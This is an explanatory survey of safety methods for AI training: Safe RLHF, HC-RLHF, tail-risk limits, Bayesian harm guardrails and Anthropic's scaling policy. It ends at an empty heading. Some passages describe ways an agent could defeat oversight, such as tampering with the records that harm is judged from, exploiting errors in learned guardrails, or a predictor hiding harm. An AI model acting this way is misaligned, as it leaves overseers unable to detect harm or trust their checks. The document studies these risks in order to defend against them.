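A single reward score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to commit a crime, detailed instructions are more helpful, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one verdict must decide how much each matters. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately, then used those judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one combined verdict.

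### Safe RLHF and the price of harm

The cost model learns from comparisons, as a reward model does, but gives the more harmful reply the higher score. Annotators also labelled each reply as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. An extra part of the training uses these labels to push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Comparisons alone could not set the boundary at zero, because they depend only on differences between scores.

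Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a cost of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × average cost.

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable price on harm like the one in OptPess-PrimalDual. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives an explicit update rule:

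new λ = λ × e^(α·λ·J),

where J is a moving average of how far the cost is above the limit and α is the step size. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the price rises to 1.22 if the cost is 2 above the limit and falls to 0.82 if it is 2 below.

Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable penalty weight for harm with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight. People judged 53.08% of the model's replies to test prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds.

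Safe RLHF uses the reward and cost scores as measured, with no optimistic adjustment to reward or pessimistic adjustment to cost. A model can therefore meet the harm limit because its measured average cost happens to be lower than its true average cost.

### A pessimistic search and a held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added pessimism about harm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training.

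1. Train a candidate model to maximise the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to: average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.
2. Let the candidate answer the m held-out prompts, and score its replies with the cost model.
3. Calculate an upper bound U = average cost + t × standard deviation/√m. Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the error probability δ. For δ = 10% and a large m, it is 1.28.
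4. Return the candidate if U ≤ τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The inflation factor in the first step is K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of replies in a training batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the 4 and the 2 because they worked well in practice. With B = 128, m = 4,000 and δ = 10%, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, training must bring the average cost about 5 points below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only about 0.2 points. The training margin is larger because training tries many versions of the model on the same prompts, and some will look safe by luck.

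With the limit at zero, a candidate with a measured average of −0.5 gets an upper bound of −0.3 and passes. A candidate with a measured average of −0.1 gets an upper bound of +0.1 and fails, although its average is within the limit.

An unsafe candidate passes only if its true average cost is above τ but the upper bound U is not. U is then below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds however training found the candidate, because training never used the held-out prompts. LoSBO separates the search from the safety test in the same way.

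The t formula assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is usually reasonable for 4,000 replies. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires the costs to lie in a known range. For a range of −30 to 30, this version increases the margin from 0.2 to 1.0.

The theorem counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. In practice, the developer may then go back to the starting model, which may not be safe. Dai and colleagues' starting model gave harmful replies to more than half of their test prompts.

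### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, with δ = 10%. They used a public dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness.

To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 resampled training examples each time. No run returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 independent runs would succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the theorem. However, every candidate passed the held-out test, so the experiment shows that the inflated limit produces safe candidates but gives little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones.

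A second experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held-out examples. Safe RLHF met harm limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single run.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare replies to 100 new prompts. For LLaMA3.2-3B, it rated HC-RLHF's reply more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%. The theorem does not predict the gain in helpfulness, which is surprising because a stricter limit on harm leaves fewer policies to choose from.

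### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score for replies to prompts from the same distribution as the held-out ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method doesn't return a model whose average exceeds the limit.

This does not guarantee a limit on true harm. If the cost model scores a harmful reply at −3, testing more prompts won't reveal the mistake. Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, misclassified about one reply in seven.

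The limit in HC-RLHF is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the part of training that uses the safe and harmful labels. They considered it an artificial way to spread the scores apart. Without it, a score of zero does not necessarily mark the border between safe and harmful.

A model can also exceed the limit when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose its replies have an average harm score of −4 on ordinary prompts and 16 on hostile ones. If 10% of the test prompts are hostile, the overall average is −2. If that share rises to 25% after release, the overall average becomes +1, although the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of prompts.

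The test also doesn't limit how harmful the worst reply can be. If one reply in 100,000 is catastrophic, a test with 4,000 replies has about a 4% chance of containing one.

### Average limits and tail limits

The two policies below have the same average cost. The last two rows use the values of K, m and δ from the earlier example.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 99% of replies | −2 | −3 |
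| Cost of the other 1% | −2 | 97 |
| Average cost | −2 | −2 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −2 | 7 |
| Upper bound in the held-out test | −2 | −1.8 |
| Inflated cost during training | −2 | 2.9 |

With a limit of zero, Policy B easily passes the held-out test, although about 40 of the 4,000 test replies would have a harm score of 97. It fails the inflated limit used in training, because that limit penalises a large standard deviation. This protection is partly accidental, because the inflation factor shrinks as batches get larger, and with very large batches Policy B would pass the training limit too.

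In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". If one reply has a harm score of −10 (very safe) and another has a score of 5 (unsafe), the average is −2.5, so the first offsets the second. Their method, RePO, prevents this by replacing each score with max(score, 0). Training applies the harm penalty only to unsafe replies and optimizes safe ones for helpfulness alone.

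Their results show that compensation happens in practice. A Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit of zero, but its own cost model rated 9.4% of its replies unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 3.9%. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72% of RePO's replies safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. RePO pushes every reply towards the limit but doesn't guarantee that any of them meets it.

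*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) enforces a limit on each reply while the model is writing it. Its program, InferenceGuard, gives the reply a harm budget and puts a very large penalty on any continuation that would use it up. The paper proves that an ideal solution is safe with probability one, but the program can compare only a limited number of continuations. Its safety rate was 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% with a model already trained with Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against harm during writing.

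A tail limit lies between these two approaches. Like ORAC's limit, it caps the average cost of the worst cases, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to rewards instead, to raise the average score of the worst replies.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RAD, which sorts the harm scores of the new model's replies and of the starting model's replies, compares the two lists rank by rank, and requires a weighted average of the reductions to reach a set amount. Putting all the weight on the highest scores gives a tail limit. Because RAD measures improvement over the starting model, adding a constant to every score has no effect, so the scores don't need a meaningful zero.

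However, RAD does not subtract increases in cost from the reductions. With equal weights, a model could meet the requirement by making its safe replies safer while its worst replies got worse. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee is exact only when there are no increases in cost.

According to the cost model, 97% of replies were safe with the tail limit, 92% with equal weights and 93% with Safe RLHF. Replies from the tail-limited model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's and were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, GPT-4o mini chose the tail-limited model's reply in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. A gentler weighting, which rises exponentially towards the highest costs, did better against Safe RLHF, with 28.0% of its replies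 chosen to Safe RLHF's 19.9%.

Experiments with simulated robots show that a tail limit can also fail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms on navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. One algorithm had an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. In crowded environments, stricter limits, including tail limits, destroyed the reward without bringing the tail within budget. In running tasks, tail limits worked and the robots kept their reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that whether a tail limit works depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A language model can nearly always produce a safe reply by declining, but for some prompts no reply is both safe and useful.

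### The case against learned cost models

All these limits depend on the scores being right. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model gives many safe replies the wrong score, for two reasons.

Pandit and colleagues first argue that comparisons can push a safe reply's cost above zero. If annotators compare two harmless replies, the cost model must give one of them a higher cost. Five replies also produce ten comparisons but have only five safety labels.

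This count doesn't match the training formula that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both replies' labels in every comparison, so five replies contribute 20 label terms. When a safe reply's score reaches zero, each label term pushes it down with a force of 1/2, and each comparison with a safer reply pushes it up with a force of less than 1/2. The net force is downward, provided the cost model is flexible enough to score each reply separately. The objection is much stronger against HC-RLHF, whose cost model has no label terms.

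The second argument is that the cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it rated a reply unsafe for advising someone to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on 2,500 replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe without comparing them with each other. They then had both models judge 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model and asked human experts to check the results.

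| Cost model | Replies rated safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |

Safe RLHF's cost model rejected at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe. When it rated a reply safe, it was wrong roughly 9% of the time, about as often as the replacement. Its main fault here was false alarms, which make a model less helpful without making it safer. On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the replacement scored at least 0.91 out of 1 and the original at most 0.32.

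These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that a Safe RLHF cost model rated about 91% of a Safe RLHF model's replies safe, compared with 9% in Pandit and colleagues' study. Pandit and colleagues used more hostile prompts and may also have applied a different cutoff. There is good evidence that false alarms occur, but how often they occur is uncertain.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable weight on harm with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average harm score exceeds the limit. In 1,172 comparisons with Safe RLHF, people judged the new model's reply less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. The researchers criticise Safe RLHF for controlling only the average, but acknowledge that their own limit also covers only the average.

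Even a better cost model would make mistakes, but the held-out test doesn't need a cost model. The theorem behind HC-RLHF works for any cost that people can measure on independent replies. Experts could label 4,000 held-out replies as 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The average cost would then be the share of harmful replies, and very safe replies could no longer offset dangerous ones. At δ = 10%, the Hoeffding margin would be 1.7 percentage points, so if the experts found 40 harmful replies (1%), the upper bound would be 2.7%. This bound would apply to harm as experts judge it, but only for prompts like those in the test.

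## Bayesian guardrails: blocking actions on the worst plausible theory

Developers run a held-out test once, before release, and a model can pass even if a small share of its replies are harmful. That isn't good enough when a single mistake can lead to a *trap*, a state from which there is no recovery, such as a wrecked car or a dead patient. SafeOpt and SOOPER avoid traps by starting from a safe seed or fallback policy that somebody provides. A Bayesian guardrail uses a list of theories about how the world works, each with a probability, and blocks an action if any credible theory predicts too much harm.

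### Why an agent can't try everything

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can always return to any state.

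Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They study agents that are guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. This standard is weak because it only requires the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap meets it.

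Even so, such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button five times. In one possible world, identical to the real one so far, the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. Because the agent must become optimal in that world too, it has to press the button again, and the same argument applies after every later press. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is at most about 1 in 23,000.

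The theorem applies when the real world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to reach any state in which it would be. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

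An agent that simply maximises expected reward can avoid this fate, because at some point it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, which avoided the risk but left open the possibility that he was missing out.

### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

When exploring is dangerous, an agent can leave it to someone else. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent starts with a probability for each of many world models and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then makes each decision as follows.

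1. Take the most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
2. For every policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. Select the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor would earn more in that world than the selected policy's worst-case value plus a random margin, let the mentor act. Do the same if the worst-case value is zero.

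Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and one yields twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to favour the better one.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, within a chosen class of computational complexity, the agent never causes E for the first time, except with probability at most

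(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true world model. The number c compares the true model with a second one, which is identical until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so the data can't rule out the second one. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any policy that causes E at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

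The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. The theorem also applies to welcome surprises, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of accident of a given complexity will avoid equally complex new kinds of success, unless the mentor produces them first.

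Pessimism can also make imitation safer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each of the demonstrator's actions. If its low estimates for two actions are 50% and 30%, it queries the demonstrator in the remaining 20% of cases. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies this to the starting model in the KL penalty. If that model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, an optimiser can exploit strange actions to which the imitator still assigns some probability. Using a pessimistic imitator instead gives the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do".

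### A bound on the probability of harm

Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about reward and accounts for harm only as lost reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat reward and harm separately. The agent can use any method to pursue reward, while a guardrail checks each proposed action and is pessimistic only about harm.

Each theory predicts the data and the probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail counts a theory as credible if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and every more probable one. It blocks the action if any credible theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold.

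The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory remains credible for as long as the system runs, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any credible theory.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's probability. Unlucky data can make the true theory look bad for a while, but on average this inverse never rises. Such a quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20 times its initial value, so the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its initial value. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to a share price. If the price multiplied by 20 more often than one time in 20, investors could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect a profit.

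Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes raising a reactor's temperature. The threshold for harm is 5%, and there are three theories about the reactor.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Corroded | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cracked | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The average probability of harm is 2.57%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. With α = 0.03, the cracked-vessel theory is credible, because its 5% probability is more than 3% of the total. The cautious bound is therefore 40%, and a guardrail that uses this bound blocks the action.

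Evidence can unblock the action. If an inspection gives a result that is one-tenth as likely under the cracked-vessel theory as under the other two, the probability of a crack falls to about 0.5%. That theory is then no longer credible, so the bound drops to 2% and the action goes ahead.

The result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.1, the guardrail would have ignored the possible crack from the start. If the three theories began with equal probabilities, α = 0.03 gives a guarantee of about 91%. A 99% guarantee requires an α below 0.0033, and then the inspection would not be enough to unblock the action.

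Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for data that consist of independent samples from a fixed source. The rule is to pick the theory with the highest product of probability and harm, here the cracked vessel, and use that theory's prediction of 40%. This is a valid upper bound after enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because such an agent doesn't produce independent samples.

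### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines and up to 25 rounds. Each machine has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the game also has a hidden list of the same kind. A machine's average payout is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a one. Individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends.

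The researchers set the threshold at the average payout expected from the best machine, so the most rewarding machines are also the most dangerous. A machine whose average equals the threshold explodes half the time, and one whose average is 2 points lower explodes about once in 44 plays.

They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

- **True theory.** A guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions at strict thresholds. When it allowed a 10% risk per play, explosions were common. That is what one should expect, because 25 plays at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.
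- **Average.** The guardrail based on the average prediction had no explosions at strict thresholds but many at looser ones, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- **Cautious bound, α near 0.** This guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This was true even at loose thresholds.
- **Cautious bound, α near 1.** This guardrail rarely rejected anything. Reward rose at first, but with the loosest threshold explosions ended so many games early that it began to fall.
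- **Cautious bound, middling α.** The results were similar to those of the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

These results are not very encouraging for the cautious bound. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with the same initial probability, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, at the end of the range where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. At values of α that let the agent earn a reasonable reward, the theorem guaranteed little or nothing, and the cautious bound had no clear advantage over the average.

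A second test shows that counting how often the bound holds can hide its failures on dangerous actions. With a large α, the bound was above the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for less dangerous actions, where a guardrail matters less. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low.

### If the true theory is missing

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. If nobody had thought of a cracked vessel, the highest prediction would have been 2% however pessimistic the choice of α, even if the true risk were 40%.

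More data may not help either. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a learner that observes a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails. If the theories put the chance of heads at 90% and 10%, a surplus of three heads makes the first 729 times as probable as the second, and a surplus of three tails reverses this. The learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one wrong theory and nearly certain of the other. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) attributes the misbehaviour of AI systems to such gaps in the theories they consider. The agent acts rationally on its beliefs, but its own actions determine which data it sees, and therefore which wrong model fits best.

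One remedy, suggested by Cohen and Hutter, is to include every world model that a computer program could describe, which makes it hard to leave out the truth. But each theory then starts with a tiny probability. If that probability halves with every extra bit of the program's length, a true theory 100 bits long starts at about 10⁻³⁰. The guardrail would need an even smaller α to count that theory as credible, and almost any frightening theory would then count as well.

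Wrong probabilities are easier to deal with than missing theories. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a game with two slot machines. In risky worlds, the better-paying machine occasionally deducts 1,000 points from the player. The cautious agent prepared for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

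| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Cautious | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Cautious | 0% | 39.6 |

Caution protected the agent from a badly wrong estimate of the danger, but in mostly safe worlds it raised the agent's median regret about 100-fold. The agent's hypotheses included both mostly safe and dangerous worlds, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the hypotheses leave out the real danger.

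Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that, instead of using a list of theories, asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too different from those it has already seen. They prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the mentor, shrinks towards zero and that it asks for help less and less often, even when mistakes are permanent and the number of states is infinite.

This approach needs a reliable measure of similarity between states, because the agent must apply what it learned in one state to others nearby. Learning is also slow when a state has many dimensions. The bound on total loss grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, a million steps reduce the bound on average loss per step by less than half.

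### Defining harm and computing the bound

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave open how to collect data about it. Those data will be records, which an agent might tamper with. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the records become false, the data will favour the theory about records, even though it is wrong.

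Pessimism helps here because, with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay credible until the records first go wrong. If the right theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but that protection may be gone after a successful attempt.

The guardrail is also hard to compute. It requires the probabilities of an enormous number of theories and, for every proposed action, a search for the credible theory that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both steps. The theorem doesn't cover the networks' errors, and an agent that looks for high reward might learn to find those errors.

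*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit on guards for language models that can produce any finite text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. For rules without such an algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a practical guard will make mistakes.

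### The 2026 design

LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is developing an AI system to predict events without pursuing goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes using such a system as a guardrail that rejects any agent action likely to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal version.

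The new guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A rise in p from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

This rule now uses the predictor's overall probability, averaged across theories, instead of the worst credible theory's estimate. It relies on a conservative threshold to allow for errors. In the reactor example, if leaving the temperature alone carried a 1% risk, raising it would add 0.96 to the log-odds. A threshold of 1 would allow the action, despite the 5% chance of a cracked vessel.

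The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training scores. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If harming 100 users took 100 wrong safety judgments for each, and 1% of predictors made any given error, independently of the others, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration. Real errors are not independent, and nobody can calculate either number directly.

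The theorem excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data, which were the main concern of the 2024 bound. It also measures safety by what the available data would lead an ideal reasoner to believe, so the guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects accumulated, a risk of 0.1% would become 13%, even though each answer passed a threshold of 0.1. The paper acknowledges this and leaves it to designers to show that a limit on each answer also limits the whole sequence.

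## Anthropic's capability thresholds, from ASL-3 to the 2026 rewrite

A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues proposed needs a probability of harm for every action. A company deciding whether to release an AI model has no such number, so it tests the model for dangerous abilities. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company policy of this kind. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

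### If-then commitments

The original policy consisted of *if-then commitments*, which required the company to have a stated set of safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of capability. Anthropic calls the trigger a capability threshold and the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four thresholds.

| Threshold | Capability | Required safeguards |
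|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helping the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4, not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
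| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating AI progress, to about two normal years' worth in one | At least ASL-4 security |

Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic expected that it might spend a long time unable to rule out a risk from models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold.

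The policy required no comparable proof of benefit. In its introduction, Anthropic simply expressed the belief that advanced models would bring "transformative benefits".

### How a rule-out evaluation works

Under version 2.2, an assessment had six steps.

1. Check whether a full assessment is due. It is due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both raw computation and better algorithms, or after six months of improvements to the way people use the model.
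2. List the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model.
3. Run tests that would give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
4. Try hard to get dangerous results out of the model, which researchers call *elicitation*.
5. Forecast how much better the model might do before the next assessment.
6. Send a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the case is good enough.

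Elicitation matters because a model can fail a test for reasons an attacker could remove. It may refuse to answer, or the tester may have written a poor prompt. Anthropic therefore committed to testing versions of its models without safety training, and to doing at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The best result testers obtain is a lower bound on what the model can do. It works as an upper bound on the danger only if the testers are at least as resourceful as the attackers.

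Chance can also make a test understate a model's ability. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 50 failures in 50 attempts, that upper limit is 6%.

Testers can get earlier warning by testing for an easier ability that should appear first. Anthropic used software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model couldn't do a wide range of these tasks, Anthropic considered that enough to conclude that the model hadn't reached either AI R&D threshold.

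The first version of the policy also required a safety margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate a sixfold buffer lasts about six months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because evaluation methods were not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

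In the same month, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of policy updates that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. But these omissions make a model look less capable than it is, which is the error a rule-out evaluation is supposed to prevent.

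### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because of the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that in such cases a model had clearly come near a threshold, but tests could not settle whether the model had passed it, so the company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

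CBRN-3 is hard to test directly because it concerns *uplift*, the extra help a model gives. The policy compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist training.

A trial can approximate this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet. Suppose each group has ten people, the model group averages 50% and the internet group 30%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimated benefit is 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 19. The model might barely raise scores or might more than double them, so the trial could neither establish the danger nor rule it out.

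The ASL-3 standard has two parts. The part covering deployment required Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The main tools were classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also had to monitor use, repair weaknesses quickly and vet any users given fewer restrictions.

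The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against criminals, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic expected this to occupy 5–10% of its staff. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders, arguing that large numbers of people were more likely to get unrestricted access by tricking the model than through theft. The argument is reasonable for this threshold, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it first applied.

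The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on conversations with people hired to give feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. A developer can be pessimistic about a model's capability when deciding whether to release it, yet too optimistic that the safeguards cover everyone who uses it.

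False alarms are another drawback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier that had blocked harmless biology requests to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. The new version triggered on many fewer of them.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer use these tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity".

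The problem follows from how rule-out tests work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a knowledge test 99% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model fails, the probability of danger drops to 0.3%, so the test is excellent at ruling out danger. Now suppose models improve until harmless ones also pass 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of danger only from 20% to 21%. The test can still help rule out danger when a model fails, but hardly any models do.

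Harder tests should help, and Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory. But the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute increases almost sixfold in six months, more than the fourfold increase that required a new assessment under version 2.2. By that standard, a model tested in a six-month study would be out of date when the study ended.

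The AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, had a similar problem. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged in its update log that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that no longer included AI R&D-4.

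### Version 3.0, clause by clause

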